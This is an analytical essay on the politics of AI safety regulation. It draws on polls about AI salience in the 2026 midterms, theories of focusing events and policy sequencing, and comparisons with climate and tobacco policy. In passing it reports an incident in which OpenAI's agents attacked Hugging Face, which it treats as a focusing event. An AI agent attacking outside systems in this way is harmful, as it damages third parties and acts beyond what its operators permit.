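More people choose AI when a poll lets them choose more issues, so the best evidence of change is Navigator's series, which used the same type of question each time. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. The rise is far larger than chance would produce in samples of about 1,000, but Navigator recruits respondents from an opt-in online panel, which may not represent everybody. In October, AI was still only about level with crime and taxes, while 61 percent chose the cost of living.

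The 56 percent in NBC's exit poll is the largest figure and the easiest to misread. It is the share of voters who called AI and data centres, combined as one issue, crucial or major. That issue came last of five, behind government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the Iran war (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent). The five figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. Only 23 percent called AI and data centres crucial, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

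The question also didn't measure what voters wanted. Supporters and opponents of data centres could both have called the issue crucial, though 76 percent opposed having one built in their community. Most of the opposition has little to do with dangerous models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 28 percent mentioned environmental damage, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

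Voters approved 40 of the 41 local and state measures to limit data centres, according to the same source. These measures were mandates about land, water and electricity, so a person could support all of them without having an opinion on whether AI companies such as OpenAI should hire auditors.

After the election, Navigator Research asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose between opposing statements on AI. They favoured more regulation to protect against its risks by 48 points (*The Issues That Built the Blue Wave*, 2026). This is better evidence of support for safety rules than NBC's figure, but it too measures which side voters favour, not how much they care.

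Democratic and Republican voters differ more in how much they care about AI than in what they want done about it. Majorities of both want more regulation, but Pew found that 54 percent of people supporting Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 percent of people supporting Republicans. A Republican legislator who opposes a safety mandate disagrees with most Republican voters but may not lose many of their votes.

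### What theories of timing predict

The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public attention to a problem rises and falls. An alarming event makes people notice a problem experts already knew about, and they demand action because they expect a quick solution. They then learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and many become bored or discouraged. But the agencies and programmes that governments create while attention is high usually remain after it fades.

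Downs's theory implies that public alarm about AI favours measures a government can take quickly. A government can often fund an institute while people are still alarmed, but an audit law may still be in committee when they lose interest. The theory also implies that support for mandates will fall once voters learn about delayed products or higher prices.

The political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop mostly separately. A "policy window" opens when an event or an election lets somebody bring the three together, and it soon closes. Kingdon's theory predicts that governments will choose a policy that somebody has already designed.

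In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone advises campaigners to draft regulations before they are politically possible, so that the drafts are ready when an incident raises concern. For the meantime, she recommends institutes and emergency planning, because these appeal to governments that care more about growth or national security than about AI safety.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at the same time. He found that a disaster changes policy mainly when organised groups are ready to use it. In March 1989, for example, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. Congress had been arguing for well over a decade about a law on oil spills, partly over whether it should override stricter state laws. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act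 in August 1990 and left the state laws in force.

The parallel with the FRONTIER Act is encouraging for supporters of mandates, since preemption was a major obstacle in both cases. However, television viewers saw weeks of pictures of seabirds dying from the oil spill, and an AI agent breaking into a computer system is much harder to film.

The choice probably also depends on the kind of event. Deborah Stone, who studies how people explain social problems, argued in 1989 that political actors fight over the cause of a problem because the cause determines who has to fix it. If an incident seems to result from a company's carelessness, the obvious remedy is to impose a duty on the company. If it shows that nobody understands the technology, research looks like a better answer. The Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957, though no American company was at fault, and Congress responded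 by creating a space agency and funding science education.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared how several rich countries regulated corporate takeovers. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because the subject was technical and voters ignored it. They did worse on executive pay, which voters noticed. If the same pattern holds for AI, governments will rely on voluntary agreements and industry-written standards while few voters follow the issue, and will impose mandates once many do.

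The last theory explains how an issue can influence politicians even if most voters never think about it. John List and Daniel Sturm (2006) studied environmental spending by American states over about three decades. Compared with governors barred by term limits from running again, those who could run spent more on the environment in states with many members of environmental groups and less in states with few. Elections seem to have pushed governors towards the side with more committed voters.

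Suppose 2 percent of voters in a district vote on AI alone, about the share that called it the biggest issue in Puck's July poll. If three-quarters of them want stricter rules, a candidate who supports such rules gets 1.5 percent of the total vote from this group, and an opponent gets 0.5 percent. That one-point difference is enough to decide a close race but would not matter in a safe seat. If 6 percent of voters voted on AI alone and split the same way, the difference would be three points.

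These voters can only reward a candidate if they see a difference between the parties, and so far many don't. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, and *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) finds that many trust neither.

### From Paris to the midterms

In February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone contrasts this with Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, held in the same series. The table shows what happened next.

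| Date | Event | A measure of opinion at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | California and New York enact frontier AI laws | 7% put AI among their top five priorities |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos model causes concern | 1% in battleground districts call AI the top priority for Congress |
| Early July 2026 | Illinois enacts its audit law | 4% call AI the biggest or second biggest issue |
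| Later in July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and the FRONTIER Act reaches the House | None |
| August 2026 | OpenAI asks California for stricter rules | 11% put AI among their top five priorities |
| September 2026 | OpenAI asks Congress for binding rules | 16% |
| October 2026 | British ministers promise to add AI incidents to their cyber bill | 21% |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | 56% call AI and data centres a crucial or major factor |

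All three state laws passed while salience was low, when the simplest version of Culpepper's theory implies that companies should have been able to prevent them. But the first two laws mostly required what large developers already did, and two of those developers supported the Illinois audit. Low salience may have kept the laws mild without stopping them. Either way, a government can pass a frontier AI mandate when the public is paying little attention.

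Concern about Mythos had little visible effect on what voters wanted. The share of Annenberg's respondents who thought the government had done too little rose from 65 percent in February and March to 68 percent in June and July, a difference that could be chance. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) shows that in mid-May, after the first alarm about Mythos, AI was still a minor issue for the 1,500 likely voters surveyed in the most competitive House districts.

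Mythos had a bigger effect on officials. The administration set up voluntary reviews of new models and used export controls on Mythos and Fable, neither of which needed a vote in Congress. Birkland's theory can explain the difference. Officials were alarmed by the harm Mythos might do, which specialists could understand from test results, but there was no disaster for the public to see.

The Hugging Face attack was a better focusing event because it had a victim and a company to blame. It also fits Stone's argument, because much of the debate afterwards was about what developers should be required to do. OpenAI itself asked for rules requiring developers to monitor models during training, and members of Congress proposed stricter bills. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed,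 according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Mandates were already on the agenda before the attack. The Obernolte–Trahan draft had included safety plans, audits and incident reports since 4 June. People who wanted a response to the attack therefore had a proposal ready, as Kingdon's theory predicts.

### Incidents or the election?

Navigator's series can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the campaign. Concern about AI rose by only four points between December and August, a period that includes both Mythos and the attack. It rose by another ten points in the next two months. By then more details of the attack had come out, the Medicare breach in Australia was in the news, and candidates were campaigning against data centres. Boudreau reports that opposition to a local data centre rose from 32 percent in December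 to 58 percent in September. This may have raised concern about AI in general.

Still, when Navigator asked people in October for their top two concerns about AI, 44 percent chose safety and security, compared with 35 percent each for the economy and the effects on society. The safety and security option included scams as well as threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show how many people were thinking about frontier models.

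Britain is a partial comparison because it had the same news but no general election in 2026. After the summer's incidents, ministers proposed new powers over AI in a cyber security bill, and in October they gave AISI more money. Incidents therefore seem able to push a government towards both regulation and funding without an election, although Britain did change prime minister.

In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act includes extra incident reporting and duties for AI systems that help build other models. These provisions look like responses to what happened in AI over the summer and autumn. But Democrats had wanted to let stricter state laws survive as early as June, before the attack, when they didn't have a majority. The incidents probably influenced the bill's requirements for developers, while the election changed whose agreement Trahan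 needed in the House.

Elections can also change policy before anybody votes. In 2025 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, said that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, while running for re-election, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He lost the election. President Trump, who can't run again, kept supporting data centres. List and Sturm's theory predicts this difference, but two politicians are very weak evidence for it.

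The theory is less helpful in explaining why California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but later signed SB 53. He made both decisions in his final term, so the term limit can't account for the change.

### What the new majority can do

Politicians and journalists disagree about what the election meant. Casar called it the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Brad Carson of Public First expects AI safety to be a litmus test for politicians of both parties in 2028, as Miller and colleagues report. CBS News (2026) describes the result as a referendum on Trump, driven largely by the economy. The survey researchers in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party and ideology. But these opponents could also be more likely to have some other complaint about Trump that the survey didn't measure.

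A mistaken reading of an election can influence Congress. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson studied the American elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, after which many people thought voters had sent a clear message. Members of Congress voted differently from usual for some months before returning to their old habits. If members believe that voters demanded AI rules in 2026, the first half of 2027 may be the best time to pass some.

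The new majority's most immediate power is to investigate. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The companies can refuse for now, but from January the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas. The president can't veto a subpoena, which can force a company to hand over documents about a past incident but can't make it install a safeguard.

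More than two dozen House members from both parties are also preparing for the next incident. They have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI failures and quickly inform Congress, Lau and colleagues report. The caucus is the sort of organised group that Birkland thought a focusing event needs.

A mandate still has to get past the filibuster and the president. The National Law Review suggests that AI measures could be attached to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill or appropriations. That route especially suits a budget increase for CAISI, because appropriations bills fund agencies. Voters who wanted regulation could get more research funding first, because it is easier to enact.

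Congress also has little time to act. The next presidential election is 22 months after the new Congress begins, and Democrats disagree about whether to rely on standards, licences, liability or taxes. If Congress moved as fast after the Hugging Face attack as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would pass a law in December 2027. By then interest in the attack may have faded, though another incident could revive it.

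### What survives a change of government

A government that acts while the public is alarmed also has to consider what its successor will do. Since 2023, several governments have inherited AI policies from predecessors they disagreed with.

| Instrument | Example | What happened under the next government |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President Biden's AI order of October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on his first day |
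| Institute without a statute | US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | It survived with new names and priorities |
| Yearly appropriation | The institute's $10 million | Congress kept the amount the same |
| Statute | The EU's AI Act | A new Parliament and Commission kept its frontier duties and delayed other parts |

Biden's order was partly a mandate. It used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That requirement ended less than 15 months after Biden signed the order, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. The threshold outlasted the order because California, New York and Illinois put it into their laws.

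The institute had no power to compel anybody, but it kept testing models after the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and again in 2026. Staff, equipment and agreements that a new government finds useful help an institute survive, but they do less to protect its purpose. In Britain, Labour likewise kept the AISI that the Conservatives had founded, and in 2025 changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security".

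Yearly appropriations can be stable even though they expire. When Congress can't agree on a new budget, it usually extends the old one at about the same level, so a small programme can survive simply because nobody acts to cut it. A promise of future money is much less secure. In August 2024 Britain's Labour government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh that the Conservatives had announced without setting aside the money. In June 2025 it promised a new one.

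Statutes last longest because repealing one is as hard as passing one. If a federal mandate became law, opponents would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it, and a president who supported it could veto the repeal. The durability of the state laws has hardly been tested. California's will get an early test in January 2027, when Newsom's successor takes office.

A less durable instrument can be the better one to try first. Suppose a president who supports a safety duty has just taken office and is planning for the next eight years. An executive order starts at once, lasts four years and has an even chance of surviving the next election and lasting four more, so it provides six years of protection on average. A statute takes two years to pass and has only a 30 percent chance of doing so. If it passes, it lasts for the remaining six years, so it provides 1.8 years of protection on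 average.

Over twenty years, the order's average time in force rises only to 7.75 years if it faces the same risk at every election and nobody restores it. A statute with an even chance of passing would average nine years. A president can issue the order and seek the statute at the same time, but the order could make Congress feel less need to act.

A hostile government can also leave a statute unenforced, and Congress can bar an agency from spending money to enforce a particular rule. Duties that depend on government action are more vulnerable to this. A company can publish a safety plan without the government's help, but the FRONTIER Act's private evaluators would need licences from a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and a president who disliked the Act could leave that post empty.

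## Does funding prepare the way for regulation or take its place?

A government that pays for safety research may find it easier to regulate later, or it may feel it has already done enough. People who want binding rules therefore disagree about whether research funding helps their cause.

### Carrots that buy sticks

Public money can make a later law more practical by training people who could work for a regulator and paying for tests that the law can refer to. It can also create companies that would profit from stricter rules and lobby for them.

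Researchers have developed this argument most fully for climate policy. Many economists wanted governments to start with a price on carbon, but most governments began by supporting clean energy. CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?* sums up a 2015 defence of that order as "carrots buy sticks". Subsidies help clean-energy companies grow, and those companies then support penalties for polluters, which help them grow further. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this cycle a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey.

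*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) identifies four barriers to strict climate policy and describes how Germany and California lowered them. The last column of the table adds possible equivalents for AI.

| Barrier | How an earlier policy lowered it | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | Germany subsidised solar power when it needed about €500 per megawatt-hour of support, and the cost then fell steeply | Research that makes a safeguard cheaper |
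| Organised opponents and few organised supporters | German subsidies created companies and investors with a stake in renewable power | Support for companies that test or audit models |
| Officials without expertise | Germany's environment ministry learned from a 1991 law before designing a larger scheme in 2000 | A testing institute whose staff could advise or join a regulator |
| Other places that do nothing | California's car standards spread to other states and then influenced national ones | State laws that lead to a federal one |

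In 2010, opponents of California's climate law tried to undo it through a public vote. The new supporters, utilities and renewable energy companies, helped defend the law, and it survived.

But a group that depends on one policy for its income may resist the next. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies opposed a stricter carbon price because it would have replaced their subsidies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, also warn that subsidised companies may capture too much of the money and that a country may get stuck with an inferior policy. Similarly, a laboratory that depends on AI safety grants might prefer more grants to a law that made developers do the safety work themselves.

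Pahle and colleagues set a three-part test for whether a subsidy or other early policy led to a stricter one: a barrier existed, the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and the stricter policy followed as a result. Showing that the subsidy came first is therefore not enough. They admit that the causal links are very hard to establish.

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, studied the order in which the G20 economies and 18 other countries, most of them large emitters, adopted climate policies. They sorted the policies into eight types, including research, subsidies, regulation and voluntary agreements. Countries that adopted a carbon price did so after nearly all the other types, and took 5 to 18 years on average to get there. Those with more climate policies already in place tended to set a higher price.

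This is better evidence than two case studies, but it has weaknesses. The order comes only from countries that eventually adopted a carbon price, and about 150 countries still had none at the end of 2020. The sample leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark, which were among the first to price carbon, because the data on their other policies were incomplete. The plan for a carbon price could also be the cause of the earlier policies, since a government may introduce them to prepare for it.

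The finding also concerns carbon prices, whereas a safety mandate is more like ordinary regulation. In the American data, regulation came before voluntary agreements in three of the six sectors and in the same year in the other three. Climate policy therefore gives little support to the idea that gentler measures have to come before mandates.

### Who would lobby for stricter AI rules?

Solar subsidies created companies that compete with coal. Grants for alignment research mostly create academic jobs, and their recipients usually sell nothing that a mandate would make developers buy. Auditors, private evaluators and security companies are more like solar companies, because a law requiring their services would bring them customers.

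The social scientists Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons use the term instrument constituency for a network of people attached to a particular policy tool. They developed the idea by studying emissions trading, which economists, consultants, think tanks and companies had promoted together. Some members of such a network may believe the tool works better than the alternatives, while others may expect it to bring them contracts or careers. Members may also look for new problems to solve with the tool.

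An interest group for AI auditing seems to be forming. Fathom, which favours private oversight, sponsored California's law on approving evaluators, and the Illinois audits will soon give auditors a financial reason to defend auditing. They may then recommend audits for chatbots, medical software and other things that worry legislators. This helps campaigners who want audits, but it could hurt those who think a limit on releasing dangerous models would work better.

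Illinois created demand for auditors with a mandate, before many qualified ones existed. A mild mandate may therefore do more than a research grant to build a group that will support stricter rules. Voluntary testing could even create a group that opposes mandatory testing in order to keep developers' goodwill.

### A reason to wait

The best-documented use of research as a delaying tactic comes from the American tobacco industry. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette executives met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would pay for research into tobacco and health. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

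The council funded real scientists, and some of them did respectable work. But industry lawyers selected some of the projects, and much of the research concerned the basic biology of disease rather than whether cigarettes caused cancer. The companies kept telling the public that this question was still open. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, and that the council had been part of the scheme.

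Congress didn't require a health warning on cigarette packets until 1965. Nobody can say how much earlier it would have acted without the council, because tobacco companies and farmers also had powerful allies in Congress.

Public research had the opposite effect. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published one of the main studies linking smoking to lung cancer, with support from Britain's Medical Research Council. In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and Congress passed the law on warnings a year later. Publicly funded scientists could report that cigarettes were harmful without hurting their funders' sales.

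AI safety research isn't always clearly public or private. OpenAI helped pay for the Alignment Project, for example, but a government institute runs it. The source of the money probably matters less than who chooses the questions, who may publish the answers and who decides whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Public funding doesn't guarantee that these decisions are made well. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its taxpayer-funded assessments.

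Governments can also use public research as an excuse to delay regulation. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year acid rain research programme that eventually cost more than $500 million. For much of the decade the Reagan administration opposed new limits on power station emissions, arguing that scientists needed to learn more. The research was useful, but Congress passed the limits only after a president who wanted them took office. It did so in 1990, before the programme had published its final assessment.

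A cheap measure can also weaken support for a stronger one, even if nobody intends it to. In an experiment published in 2019, 70 percent of people supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy offered. Among people who were also offered a cheap measure that would sign households up to renewable electricity unless they opted out, only 55 percent supported the tax, although they could choose both.

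Training in public policy didn't prevent the effect. Among alumni of a policy school, 76 percent supported the tax when asked about it first, but 59 percent did when asked about the cheap measure first. In another experiment, support for the tax recovered when people learned how little the cheap measure would achieve.

A research budget is a different kind of measure, and answering a survey is much easier than voting on a bill. Still, the experiments suggest that campaigners who ask for research money should also say what the research can't do.

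Funding research may be worthwhile even if it reduces support for a mandate. Suppose that without research, a legislature has an even chance of passing a mandate that would save society $200 million, so the expected benefit is $100 million. If research produces a better test that doubles the mandate's benefit to $400 million, funding it is worthwhile as long as the chance of passing the mandate stays above 25 percent, before counting the cost of the research and any delay.

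### Should campaigners ask for money or a law?

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (March 2025), Fox, of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, advised campaigners to seek public funding for alignment research while regulation was out of reach. Fox argued that few voters were paying attention, so politicians had little to gain from costly rules. Fox also argued that research was cheap and that politicians of any party could support it as a defence against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. If the research failed, governments would at least learn that they couldn't count on a technical solution.

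Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund. He estimated that the world spent at most $400 million a year on alignment. Eleven countries that had set up safety institutes, or promised to, could increase that total almost tenfold by contributing the equivalent of 1 percent of their governments' research spending.

He also warned that AI companies have an incentive to make themselves hard to regulate before the public starts to worry, for instance by becoming essential to the economy or to national security. This counts against his own advice because, if he is right, a government that spends those years only on research may no longer be able to pass a strong law.

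*An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of forum posts from the same spring, argues for pursuing legislation now. It estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and claims that the field has largely completed the abstract research it needed. People who share this view add that companies will oppose a bill whenever it appears, so waiting doesn't avoid opposition. They also think advocates learn mainly by trying to pass bills. Legislation is also slow. On one optimistic estimate, even a very popular federal bill introduced in May 2025 might not have produced working rules until October 2027.

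The two sides are partly discussing different funding. Fox wants governments to pay scientists to make AI safer, while the forum posts discuss whether donors should fund policy research or lobbying. A donor could follow both pieces of advice by paying lobbyists to ask for a government budget for alignment research. The two sides mainly disagree about what those lobbyists should ask for first.

Events since then have partly favoured the advocates. California enacted SB 53 about six months after Fox's article, and New York and Illinois followed, so the states were more open to regulation than Washington. But Fox was right that Congress wasn't ready to pass a mandate. He also expected an event within one to three years that would make the public take notice, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face 16 months after the article. By his own reasoning, the case for asking only for research is now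 much weaker.

### What have AI laws taken from public institutes?

If funding prepares the way for regulation, some of what public scientists have learned should appear in laws, codes or bills. The table shows the clearest American examples.

| Public work | Where it appears | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 | Colorado's 2024 AI law and Texas's 2025 one, which offered a legal defence to companies that followed NIST's guidance | Enacted, but neither law was mainly about frontier models |
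| Guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | SB 1047 in California, which would have made developers consider it | Vetoed in 2024 |
| National and international standards in general | SB 53 and the Illinois law, which make developers describe how their safety plans use them | Enacted |
| CAISI's expertise in testing | The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026, which would have had CAISI license auditors | The FRONTIER Act gives the job of licensing evaluators to a new official |

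Legislators have therefore used public guidelines, and some have also wanted to use CAISI's staff. The June draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would have licensed and overseen the auditors, but developers would not have had to follow the auditors' recommendations.

No test result from AISI or CAISI seems to have clearly led to a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires officials to take international approaches into account when drawing up codes of practice, and those approaches could include AISI's methods. But developers and private evaluators use similar methods, so it is hard to tell whose work influenced the drafters.

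The institutes' findings have had a more visible effect on developers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from CAISI. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If developers fix the flaws that AISI finds, their models become safer without a law, but legislators may see less need for one.

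An institute can also influence policy through its staff, though this influence is hard to see in the text of a bill. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so AISI's work can reach ministers directly. The bill to establish CAISI in law would limit how regulators could use test information. If it passed, CAISI would probably contribute more to later regulation through its methods than through its evidence about particular companies.

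### Did places with institutes legislate later?

Institutes appear at first to replace mandates. Of eight governments, Britain, Canada, Australia and the US federal government have institutes but no frontier mandate, while the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have mandates but no separate institute. If the two were unrelated, a split this clean would occur only about once in 70 times.

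But the three states partly copied one another, so counting them as one case is fairer, and that makes the odds one in 15. South Korea also does not fit the pattern. It opened an institute in November 2024, and a month later its parliament passed an AI law with safety duties for the largest models. With South Korea included, so little overlap between institutes and mandates would occur by chance about one time in seven.

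Even a much stronger pattern wouldn't show that institutes prevent laws. A government that already dislikes regulation may set up an institute instead, in which case removing the institute wouldn't produce a law. The EU started work on the AI Act more than two years before Britain founded AISI. American states can rely on federal testers, so they have less reason to hire their own. The institutes are also young. Carbon pricing took at least five years to go from the first measures to the strictest one. If AI followed the same timetable, Britain would adopt a mandate in late 2028 at the earliest.

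Individual decisions are more informative. Australia dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails just after announcing an institute, so the institute looks like a replacement, although the government had already received advice to pause the guardrails. In California, by contrast, Governor Newsom requested an expert study after vetoing SB 1047, and that study helped shape SB 53.

California's experts had a narrow task and reported within nine months, and a legislator had a bill ready to use their advice. The acid rain programme had ten years, and no legislation was ready to use its results. A government's request for more research is more believable if the government sets a deadline and says what it will do with the findings.

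### How to tie the money to a duty

On economic grounds, it is better to use research and mandates together, and a legislature can write a law in which each supports the other. The weakest way to link them is to require a study. The bill to put CAISI into law would require one on whether the centre needs more powers and money, and whether it should leave NIST. Officials would have to consider stronger oversight, but Congress could ignore their conclusions.

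American drug regulation offers a model for a levy that pays for testing. Since 1992, companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration when they apply to sell new medicines. The agency used the money to hire reviewers, and typical approval times fell from about two years to about one over the following decade. The agency can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level, so legislators can't simply replace public money with the fees.

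A levy on frontier developers could easily pay for AI testing. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, a 0.1 percent charge would raise $100 million a year, the amount Representative Obernolte wanted for CAISI. Charging a share of revenue would also be safer than charging for each model approved, because the testers' income wouldn't depend on how many models they approved.

However, companies may gain influence over an agency they fund. Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated its performance goals with the industry. AI developers could use similar talks to ask for faster tests. A law could reduce this risk by letting the legislature set the levy without the developers' agreement.

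A law can create a duty that starts once a test exists. In 2007 American companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring companies to have independent laboratories test children's products. For each type of product, the duty began 90 days after the Consumer Product Safety Commission published its rules for accrediting laboratories. The law set deadlines for publishing those rules, starting with 30 days for lead paint. Even so, the commission postponed enforcement of many of the testing rules in 2009, and some stayed on hold until the end of 2011.

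An AI law could similarly require developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, starting 90 days after CAISI publishes an approved test. Developers wouldn't have to comply before a test existed, and legislators would have a reason to fund one. But an administration that opposed the duty could block it by leaving the test unfinished. The law could prevent this with a final date. The table compares the options in a hypothetical law with a final date three years after passage, ignoring the 90-day delay.

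| When the duty starts | Test ready after one year | Test ready after four years | Test never ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Year 3 | Year 3, with no approved test for a year | Year 3, with no approved test |
| When the test is ready | Year 1 | Year 4 | Never |
| When the test is ready, or in year 3 at the latest | Year 1 | Year 3, with no approved test for a year | Year 3, with no approved test |

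The last option never starts later than the others, but the law would have to specify what developers must do if the final date arrives before the test is finished. It could require an independent auditor to judge whether a developer had used the best method available. Developers that disliked this uncertainty would have a reason to help finish the test. Without a final date, developers would benefit from delaying it.
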